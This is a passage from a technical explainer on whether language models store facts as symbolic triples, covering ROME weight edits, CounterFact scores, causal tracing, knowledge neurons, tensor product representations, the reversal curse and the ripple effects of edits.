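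Multiplying $W'$ by the tower's key gives exactly $v$, because the denominator cancels. For any other key $k'$, the output changes by $L$ times the number $(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k'$. The closer this number is to zero for the Louvre's key, the less the edit changes this layer's association of the Louvre with Paris.

### Two landmarks in two dimensions

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8), so the two overlap. The value for Paris is (1, 0) and the value for Rome is (0, 1). The original matrix sends both keys to Paris:

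$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

For the Louvre, the first number of the output is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, and the second is 0.

First let $C$ be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, so that $C^{-1}k$ is just the tower's key. The gap between Rome and the present output is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the denominator is 1. The edit is then:

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

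The tower's key now gives (0, 1), which is Rome. The Louvre's key overlaps with the tower's by 0.6, so the edit also moves the Louvre's output 60% of the way from Paris to Rome, to (0.4, 0.6).

Now use (1, −0.75) as the row instead of (1, 0). This direction is orthogonal to the Louvre's key, since 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, while its product with the tower's key is still 1:

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1.25\\1&-0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

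The edit still moves the tower to Rome, and the Louvre's key gives (1, 0), so the Louvre stays in Paris. Weighting by $C$ is meant to produce this result. If the sampled text contained each landmark's key once, $C^{-1}k$ would be exactly (1, −0.75).

The update works perfectly here because there are only two keys in two dimensions. A real layer handles far more subjects than it has dimensions, so no update can be orthogonal to all their keys, and the formula instead minimizes the total squared disturbance over the sample. How independent the tower and the Louvre are in the matrix depends on how similar their keys are, whereas their lines in a knowledge base are independent whatever they contain.

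The second edit also changed all four numbers in $W$, so a ROME edit has low rank but isn't confined to a few weights. The edit cancels what this one layer used to add for the tower, but it doesn't find and remove the old fact. Any other layers that contribute "Paris" are unchanged, so the search for $v$ has to find a vector strong enough to outweigh their contributions.

### The CounterFact test

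Meng and colleagues use two criteria to distinguish knowing a fact from repeating a sentence. A change in knowledge should hold up when the wording changes, and it should leave other facts unchanged. To measure both, they built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that models initially give a lower probability than the true ones. Each comes with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the original answer is true and should not change. For the Eiffel Tower, the neighbours would be other things in Paris.

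They edited one fact at a time, using 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. They compared ROME with fine-tuning, which here means further training of one layer on the new statement, and with a constrained version that limits how far each weight can move. The scores are percentages:

| Model and method | New answer beats old on the edited prompt | New answer beats old on paraphrases | Old answer still wins for neighbours |
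|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Every method can make the model repeat the new statement. Fine-tuning also carries the change over to paraphrases, but it alters facts about related subjects. Constrained fine-tuning protects those facts but carries over poorly to paraphrases. Only ROME does well on both. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL called him a physician and credited him with the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, the same mistake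 it made before the edit.

The scores are based on a fairly easy test, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. The unedited GPT-2 XL already passes 22.2% of the time. The difference between the two probabilities is more informative. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, it averages 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt but 62.7 on paraphrases, so the edit is weaker when the wording changes.

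### Without the name "Eiffel Tower"

CounterFact's paraphrases all keep the subject's name. Informal tests, mostly on GPT-2, soon showed that an edit could fail to carry over to prompts without the name. With "Eiffel Tower" in the prompt, the edited model wrote about a tower in Rome. But it mentioned the Colosseum when given a prompt about Rome that left the name out, and it still mentioned the Eiffel Tower when given a prompt about Paris. After another edit changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model went back to French when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

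A program can look up the triple in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome) by either term, so it can answer both "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "What is in Rome?" Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits, by contrast, work in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" would take two edits.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this more systematically in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. ROME changed the edited statement itself in 96% to 100% of cases. It did much worse when they reversed statements about capitals, or replaced a field of work with the matching occupation. In one example, they edited GPT-2 XL to output that a person with a toothache should see a lawyer, but it still output "dentist" for a person with "tooth pain".

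The failure with synonyms is weaker evidence against a match with symbolic representations than the failure with reversal. A knowledge base with a symbol for toothache also can't handle "tooth pain" until someone lists it as another name for toothache. But reversing a fact requires no extra information, as long as a program can look up the fact by either item in it.

The edit can also be too strong. In the informal tests, GPT-2 mentioned Rome after the edit more often than it had mentioned Paris before, though the pattern was less clear with other cities. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, a model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". This is probably because the edit's key depends only on the subject. The edit adds something that favours "Rome" whenever the subject's name appears, and it relies on later layers to use that only when the text calls for a location.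 Unedited models have a milder version of this problem. Chughtai and colleagues found a head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about his country.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) examines how an edited answer develops inside GPT-2 XL. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the first sign of South Africa in the original model appears at layer 39, where "Cape" enters the ten highest-ranked tokens. After a ROME edit that changes his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" ranks first by layer 24. If the edit had only replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. This is a single example, but it suggests that the inserted answer skips part of the computation that normally produces the answer.

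Occasionally a single edit severely damages the model. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. Earlier work had traced such collapses to the denominator in the formula for $L$, which can become tiny when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. This makes the update enormous, and here it was about a thousand times outside its normal range. Comparable edits about Germany and Sri Lanka, where the subject was longer or came later in the prompt, did no such damage.

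### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts in the middle MLP layers, then changed those facts by editing there with ROME. The success of the edits seemed to confirm the tracing, but both results were averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited it at nine different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, the edit should work best at the layers with the strongest traces.

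Tracing effects did not predict how well edits worked. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest traces at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range normally edited, but edits inside that range still changed them.

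This is partly because ROME worked well at almost every tested layer, which left little variation for tracing to predict. On a scale where 100% means that the new answer reaches a probability of one, ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Much of the 94.7% explained by the choice of layer probably reflects the failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other measures of success, other editing methods, and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tasks and methods, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation, even though the choice of layer explained only 58.5% on average. The link was clearest in an artificial task built to resemble tracing, where the model had to give the true answer despite noise added to the subject, but tracing still explained only about 3% more.

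Hase and colleagues tentatively suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them happen to do so. An edit at one layer can override what the others add. Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar, partly because swapping neighbouring layers in a transformer changes its behaviour very little. But Hase and colleagues note that rearranging layers more freely does great damage, so where information enters the residual stream ought to matter.

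Tracing also finds the same fact in different layers depending on the prompt's wording, whereas a symbolic triple has one location regardless of wording. Benz and colleagues traced three prompts about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL. The strongest layer was 16 for "is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in".

A successful edit may be even weaker evidence of where a fact is stored than these results suggest. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) developed a way to find the best possible edit at any chosen location in a model. In their example, optimal edits at random locations changed the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. They edited internal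 representations, whereas ROME edits weights, so their result extends to ROME only by analogy, but the same reasoning applies. Researchers who use an edit as evidence of location have to show that the same edit fails elsewhere.

### The knowledge neuron thesis

In 2022, Dai and colleagues made the bolder claim that two to five MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons, hold each fact in BERT. They scored each neuron by how strongly the probability of the right answer responded as the neuron's activation rose from zero to its normal value, and kept the neurons that scored highly across many prompts for the fact. Setting these neurons to zero made the right answer less probable and left other words largely unaffected.

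Niu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar. In "Carl cures those horses", "those" has to be plural to match "horses". Using 1,000 such sentence pairs, they traced the grammatical number of these words in BERT to two neurons. The method identified one neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the other for most nouns paired with "this" or "that". By the method's measures, grammatical number was as localised as facts about the world, and its neurons were in the same top layers as the neurons for facts.

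Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely. It also affected "scattered", which can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often accompanies a plural one. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together and to match the grammatical rule only approximately. Suppressing the neurons also had small effects, reversing the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests on two other models in which editing knowledge neurons produced the desired answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time. In Meng and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 XL, such edits scored 28.7%, against 22.2% for no edit.

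Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Their evidence is strong against the idea that a handful of neurons holds a fact. It is weaker as a general argument against stored facts, because the same kind of machinery can hold both grammar and facts. The grammar result shows that the method finds neurons that influence a word, whatever the reason the model produces it, so finding such neurons for "Paris" is not evidence of having found a fact.

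### What survives of the localised fact

Defenders of ROME can point out that the location of an edit affects how well it works. Meng and colleagues tried every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, were best at carrying over to paraphrases while leaving neighbouring subjects unchanged. When they edited attention near the end of the prompt instead, the model repeated the new statement but failed on paraphrases. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the importance of the last subject token, but they object to using it to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact. ROME's poor performance on reversed statements is not a refutation either, since it may only mean that a transformer's units are smaller than a triple, with one association from the tower to its city and another from the city to the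 tower.

The scores for neighbouring subjects are the best evidence for some kind of unit. A method that only pushed the model towards "Rome" should have moved the other Paris landmarks as well, as fine-tuning did. With ROME, the share of neighbours that kept their answer fell by only 2.7 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J. So one can add an association to a transformer more or less separately from the rest. This does not show that the model had stored the original fact as a separate item, because an edit can override a fact spread over many layers just as well as one kept in a single place.

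Writers on the subject still confuse these claims. The 2025 survey *Memory in Large Language Models* credits Meng and colleagues with the first proof that GPT-style models store facts in locally editable modules. They claimed only to have found evidence for this, and later results weaken the claim about storage. "Localised" can mean that a fact can be read from a few components alone, that disturbing a few components changes the model's answer, or that editing a few weights changes it. A single line in a knowledge base meets all three descriptions, but in a transformer each has to be tested separately.

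On the second meaning, results from newer models broadly support the early findings. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to four models, some of them diffusion models, which fill in masked positions instead of predicting the next token. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, mostly in the MLP layers, and a late site at the answer, mostly in attention. Recall was more spread out in the diffusion models. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025), a small proof of concept, also describes factual recall as localised, unlike reasoning by association.

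*Moir* (2026) traced the MLP layers of three recent families of open models and found that factual recall was most concentrated in Qwen3, earliest in Llama-3.1 and most spread out in OLMo2. The Qwen3 result may be incomplete, because tracing only the MLP layers would miss the large role of early attention that *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* reported for Qwen-based models. *Moir* also stresses that the weights involved in recalling facts are entangled with those for unrelated abilities such as code and mathematics. It selected a block of seven neighbouring layers to edit in each model, so the edit is much less localized than changing one line in a file.

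The location can also depend on the form the knowledge takes. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J and three newer models of seven or eight billion parameters. In the newer models, the strongest effects came in earlier layers when the prompt gave a rule as a formula or in words than when it gave a particular instance. Changing the rule consistently would therefore mean editing several places.

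Even for a single prompt, a model can have several routes through its layers that are each sufficient to produce the answer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) identified sequences of layers that could each restore the right answer, then joined the early steps of one to the later steps of another. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 32.8% in Qwen3 8B. Sometimes several layers in one route performed the same function as a single layer in the other. Deleting in(Eiffel-Tower, Paris) from a symbolic database removes that entry for every query, whereas disabling one of these routes in a transformer may leave another that still leads to "Paris".

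## Does the stored fact have separate parts, as a triple does?

A triple has parts that recur in other triples, and the position of each part shows its role. A fact stored in a language model could occupy one small place and still have no internal structure, just as a single number in a code book can stand for a whole sentence. Showing that certain weights help to produce "Paris" therefore doesn't show how they represent the fact.

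### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time lacked such structure and so could not be good models of the mind. One of their examples was the inference from "A and B" to "A". In a symbolic system, the expression for "A and B" contains the expression for "A", so a single rule that copies out the first part works for every conjunction. A network could instead have a unit for "A and B" that switches on a unit for "A" and a unit for "B". This gives the right inference, but the unit for "A and B" has no parts, even though its label does, and every new conjunction needs its own unit and links.

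Fodor and Pylyshyn called the parts of a complex expression its constituents. They used constituents to explain the systematicity of thought, for example that people who can understand "Jo loves Sam" can also understand "Sam loves Jo". In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) gives three requirements for this example. A system must use the same representations of Jo, Sam and loving in both sentences, the same representations of the two roles (the one who loves and the one who is loved), and the same way of combining them.

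Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could meet these requirements by implementing a symbolic system, but argued that the symbols would then explain its thinking and the network would only be the hardware. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe two common replies, that specialised networks can be more systematic than the two critics claimed and that people can be less systematic. Later experiments partly supported the critics, because even newer kinds of network often failed to generalise systematically after training on perfectly systematic data. Large language models do better, although a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can still alter their behaviour unexpectedly. But behaviour alone can't show whether their representations have constituents.

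### Smolensky's reply

The simplest way to combine two vectors is to add them, but the sum doesn't preserve their order. The tower's vector plus the vector for Paris is the same whether the tower is in Paris or Paris is in the tower. In the late 1980s, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation to solve this problem. It gives each role its own vector and multiplies the vector of each filler (the item that occupies a role) by the vector of its role before adding the results.

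Suppose the filler vectors are (2, 1) for the tower and (1, 3) for Paris. The role vectors are (0.6, 0.8) for the thing located and (0.8, −0.6) for the location. These are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and they are at right angles. Multiplying a column by a row binds each filler to its role:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

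$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.6\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\2.4&-1.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

To find out where the tower is, multiply $T$ by the role vector for the location:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.6-0.6\\2.4+0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

The result is exactly the vector for Paris, because the tower's role vector is at right angles to the one used in the query and so the tower's part of the sum disappears. Multiplying by the other role vector gives (2, 1), the tower. Swapping the two fillers would give a different matrix, with rows (2.2, −0.4) and (2.6, 1.8), so the representation also distinguishes the true statement from the false one. The example leaves out the relation "in", which could be a third filler with its own role.

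Every number in $T$ mixes a contribution from the tower with one from Paris, so nobody could point to the Paris part as they could point to a word in a line. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that such parts are not there. They argued that a symbol is present whenever the expression containing it is, so it can have effects, whereas a filler in a tensor product is present only if something extracts it. In slides from a later talk, Smolensky (2019) replies that symbolic theories have a similar problem, because they stipulate systematicity and don't explain it. He also limits his claim to what networks can represent and process, not what they can learn.

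### Do trained networks have this structure?

Pavlick argues that, since even Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks could implement symbols, the main question is whether networks learn to do so when their design doesn't favour it. Test scores alone can't answer this empirical question, which also requires evidence about a network's internal workings.

Pavlick's own group trained image classifiers to apply invented labels such as "dax" to pictures, where each label depended on a combination of shape, layout and type of line. Although nobody trained the networks to report these features separately, a network encoded a circle in the same way under different labels, and the researchers could remove its information about shape without affecting its information about layout. This is close to the reuse of a symbol. Pavlick also cites an edit that Meng and colleagues made to GPT-2, which changed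 Pierre Curie's field to medicine. That example is weaker, since the later results on editing show that a new association can override an old one, whatever its structure.

Boleda (2025) sets a less demanding standard in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*. She calls a process near-symbolic if a small part of the network has a causal role in handling one linguistic construct. She finds the clearest evidence in grammar and regards conceptual meaning as much fuzzier. The neuron favouring plural words that Niu and colleagues found in BERT would probably count. But it has no places for a subject and an object, so this kind of evidence can't show that a fact has the structure of a triple.

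A more direct test comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, with Smolensky among the researchers. They asked whether they could replace a network's vectors with tensor products without changing its behaviour. Their first example was a small network that reverses lists of letters. One half of it turns the list into a single vector $E$, and the other half produces the reversed list from $E$. They fitted this formula to the vectors:

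$$E\approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for a letter, $r_i$ is the vector for its position, and $\otimes$ is the column-by-row multiplication used above. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ reshape the result to fit the network's vectors. The researchers then gave the second half of the network the formula's output in place of $E$. When each role recorded a letter's distance from both ends of the list, the network still reversed at least 99.98% of lists correctly in each of ten training runs. When every letter had the same role, the network did very badly, so a formula of this kind isn't guaranteed to fit.

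McCoy and colleagues studied the vector at the full stop after a sentence in seven large models, ranging from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. They approximated this vector with a tensor product that had roles for subject, verb and object, and a separate network could recover every short test sentence from the approximation. This shows that the vectors contain the information, but doesn't show how the models use it. To test that, the researchers took GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and replaced its vectors for the variable part of the prompt with tensor products at every layer. They did this on six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and predicting the output of Python code. With suitable roles, average accuracy on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's.

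They also edited single parts of these representations. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the formula's contribution for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as though the prompt had mentioned polite economists. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. This partly answers Fodor and McLaughlin, because changing one constituent changed the model's behaviour in the way expected from that constituent's role.

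A model might still store "economists as subject" as one indivisible item and "economists as object" as another. To test this, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula with certain combinations of word and role left out, then used it to predict the vectors for those combinations. The predictions were much better than chance for nearly every network, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic. They can only work if the network combines words and roles in a regular way, so these results are good evidence of reusable parts.

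The match has limits. The researchers had to propose the roles themselves, and they don't claim that a transformer calculates tensor products. Several related formulas would fit equally well. The structure is also imperfect. For more complex sentences, the separate network recovered 71% from GPT-OSS's middle-layer vectors but 96% from the formula's approximations to them. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model's vectors are a noisy version of a symbolic structure and that the formula removes the noise. They take this to support Smolensky's view that neural networks approximate symbol systems.

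### Facts in the prompt

McCoy and colleagues studied structures that the prompt supplied, such as who stopped whom, which a model can build as it reads. A model usually has to get the Eiffel Tower's location from its weights, so their findings don't necessarily apply to stored facts.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2024) examines how models track which entities belong together when the facts are in the prompt. The researchers used prompts that put one person in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand. They found evidence that a model adds a kind of tag to the vectors for each person and country, and that matching tags mark a pair. When they swapped the tags without changing the names, the models swapped their answers.

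The tags record which items belong together, much like matching numbers on a coat and a cloakroom ticket. Unlike the roles in a tensor product, they do not record what each item does in the relation. But they do let the same representation of France take part in different pairings, which is one requirement for a symbol.

In later work, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt used this mechanism to build propositional probes. These probes detect items in the activations, such as a person and an occupation, and then use the tags to decide which ones go together. They output a proposition in symbolic form, such as works-as(Greg, nurse). The probes were trained on simple sentences but also worked on short stories. In some cases, they recovered what the prompt had stated even when a misleading instruction or a bias distorted the model's answer.

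This is the closest thing so far to reading triples out of a language model. But the researchers read the triples from activations while the model processes a description, and those activations don't remain for the next prompt. A probe for works-as(Greg, nurse) doesn't show that the weights contain separate parts for the Eiffel Tower and Paris.

### The reversal curse

One way to look for separate parts in the weights is to query the same fact starting from each term. A symbolic program can look up in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome) by either the tower or the city, whereas a ROME edit works only from the tower to the city. But ROME artificially changes one matrix, and a fact learned through ordinary training might behave differently.

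Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested ordinary training. They invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 further on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always had the name first, and others always had the description first. There were 30 facts in each group, with 30 paraphrases of each. The training data also included other facts in both orders, in case the model could learn from them that such statements are reversible. The researchers then asked new questions in both directions. For the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the percentages of correct answers were:

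| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When asked in reverse about facts it had learned with the name first, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one from the training data. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and the open model Llama-7B showed the same pattern, and increasing the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 documents did not help. Berglund and colleagues note that models such as GPT-4 can reverse the same facts when they appear in the prompt, so the models do have the general ability to draw this inference.

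The researchers also tested real facts. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. They then took the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs and asked GPT-4 to name each parent's child. It succeeded on only 33%, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This result is less conclusive than the first, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on. Safety training may also have made it less likely to answer questions about private individuals, although Llama models without such training showed the same imbalance.

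*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "A is B" and "B is A" are only shorthand here. A fair test needs the inverse relation, which for in(Eiffel-Tower, Paris) is contains(Paris, Eiffel-Tower), not the false in(Paris, Eiffel-Tower). The tower is also an awkward test case because many things are in Paris, so a model asked what Paris contains could correctly answer "the Louvre". The invented celebrities avoid this problem because each description fits only one person.

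### Why the direction matters

The associative memory described earlier shows how a fact can be present in a matrix but usable in only one direction. Suppose a matrix stores a single association, from the tower's key $k$ to the value $v$ for Paris, and both vectors have length one:

$$W=v\,k^{\top}$$

Multiplying $W$ by the tower's key gives Paris. The transpose of $W$, which exchanges its rows and columns, would give the tower from Paris:

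$$Wk=v\,(k^{\top}k)=v,\qquad W^{\top}v=k\,(v^{\top}v)=k$$

With $k=(0.6, 0.8)$ and $v=(1, 0)$, the matrix $W$ has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0). Its transpose turns (1, 0) back into (0.6, 0.8), so the matrix contains everything needed for the reverse answer. But a transformer's forward pass, the computation that leads from the prompt to the next token, multiplies only by $W$. If the input is the vector for Paris, the result is $Wv=(0.6, 0)$, a shorter copy of the same vector. *DiffER* (2026) likewise describes MLP layers as one-way memories, in which reaching a value does not activate its key.

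$W$ is a column multiplied by a row, like each of the two products that add up to $T$ in the tensor product example. A system that has both role vectors can extract either filler from $T$, but the transformer has no step that extracts the key from $W$. To answer the reverse question, it needs a second association, from Paris to the tower, which it can learn from sentences that mention Paris first.

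This idealisation leaves out attention and the other layers. It explains why a model that learns a fact in one direction doesn't automatically learn it in the other, but the model could still learn a general rule of storing the reverse association whenever it learns a forward one. Its training text contains plenty of such pairs.

### A failure of binding?

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) shows that the transformer design doesn't prevent models from learning to reverse facts. The researchers trained transformers on invented facts in which each entity and relation had its own learned vector instead of a name made of tokens. The models saw both directions of some facts and one direction of others, and had to predict the missing directions. Their average score was between 0.81 and 0.98, on a scale where ranking the right answer first earns 1 and ranking it second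 earns 0.5. When the researchers gave the entities two-token names and trained the models to predict those names, accuracy on reversed facts was 0.0%.

Wang and Sun conjecture that the failure has two causes. One is that a transformer represents the same entity inconsistently. Its lower layers form the representation of an entity it has read, while its upper layers form the representation of an entity it is about to name, and nothing in standard training makes the two match. In terms of the small knowledge base, the Paris that answers "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" may not be the same part as the Paris in "Paris is in France".

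The other reason is entanglement. When two names overlap, they activate some of the same entries in an MLP layer, so a training step meant for one entity also affects the other. The size of this side effect depends on $\alpha^{\top}\beta$, which measures the overlap between the two names' lists of activations, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The worked ROME edit had a similar side effect when it moved the Louvre part of the way to Rome, but here the effect arises during ordinary training. A symbolic program avoids this problem because it can keep two people separate even if their names differ by one letter.

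To test the first reason, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts an entity's internal representation instead of the tokens of its name. It learned to reverse many facts, but did worse as the network became deeper and as more entities shared part of a name, which the entanglement account predicts. Adding a special memory layer that keeps similar names apart improved the results considerably, while adding that layer to a standard transformer did not help. Both problems therefore seem to matter, at least with these artificial names. The design also required the researchers to know where in the network each entity's representation would be, which isn't generally known for a language model.

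A simpler explanation is that models learn associations in the order in which the text presents them. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with a controlled study in which training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. The study also concludes that the models understood what an inverse relation is. The order explanation is compatible with Wang and Sun's account. Order would explain why training on one direction teaches only that direction, and poor binding would explain why models don't use a general rule to infer the other.

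### How current models do

The reversal curse now looks less like a fixed limit than it did in 2023. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change to the training data raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%. It also proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts with such data.

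Large commercial models also show a smaller problem than GPT-3 did, though they have probably read many facts in both orders. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.2 and models from Google's Gemini 3 family, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They counted a fact as known only if a model could answer two direct and two reverse questions about it. The strongest models failed this test for 25% to 33% of the facts when they had to answer without first writing out their reasoning.

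Reverse questions were still harder than direct ones, but the difference disappeared when the models could choose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have stored the reverse fact and merely fail to retrieve it. But one-way storage could produce the same result. If "Tom Cruise" is on the list, a model can recall his mother from his name and check whether she matches the question. One-way storage could also explain their finding that reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly, with especially large gains on reverse questions. A model that generates the right candidate while reasoning can check it in the forward direction.

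A model that answers reverse questions better may store two separate entries, one for each direction, rather than one fact with two parts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that had learned to answer in both directions by filling in hidden parts of sentences, a training method known to reduce the reversal curse. The method worked only when the models had to predict the entity that the reverse question would ask for. The researchers found little sign of a single representation serving both directions, and measurements of the models' internal vectors fitted two separate entries better. Correcting one line in a knowledge base changes the answers to both questions, but a model with two entries would need a separate correction for each.

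## Does the model draw the consequences that a symbolic system would draw?

After the move to Rome, the small knowledge base places the Eiffel Tower in Italy only because it has a rule about places inside other places. Without the rule, it would contain in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome) and in(Rome, Italy) but would not derive in(Eiffel-Tower, Italy). Storing a fact explicitly doesn't by itself produce the fact's consequences, so a language model shouldn't fail the comparison merely because it lacks a premise or has kept an old fact that nobody removed.

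Truth maintenance is the bookkeeping that lets a symbolic program remove outdated conclusions along with the lines they came from. These records can show that two lines conflict, but not which one to give up. Philosophers call the study of that choice belief revision. In the classical theory, published in 1985 and called AGM after its three authors, an agent should stay consistent by giving up the beliefs that explain least and carry the least information. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that philosophers have proposed many ways to pick those beliefs and have not agreed on one. Such theories also usually assume that an agent sees every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real program does.

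### The ripple effects of an edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark of several thousand edits with questions about what each edit should and shouldn't change. It counts only edits that worked, and only questions for which the model already knew the other facts involved. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a question about the river in the tower's new city would count only if the model could already name the river in Rome.

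They tested ROME, the single-matrix edit that moved the tower, and two other methods. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND trains a separate network to calculate the weight changes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 XL, with examples adapted to the tower:

| What the question tests | Correct answer after the tower moves to Rome | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
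| A rule for the relation itself | The tower is in Italy | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| The edit plus a fact about the new object | The river in the tower's city is the Tiber | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| The edit plus a fact leading to the subject | The tower named after Gustave Eiffel is in Rome | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
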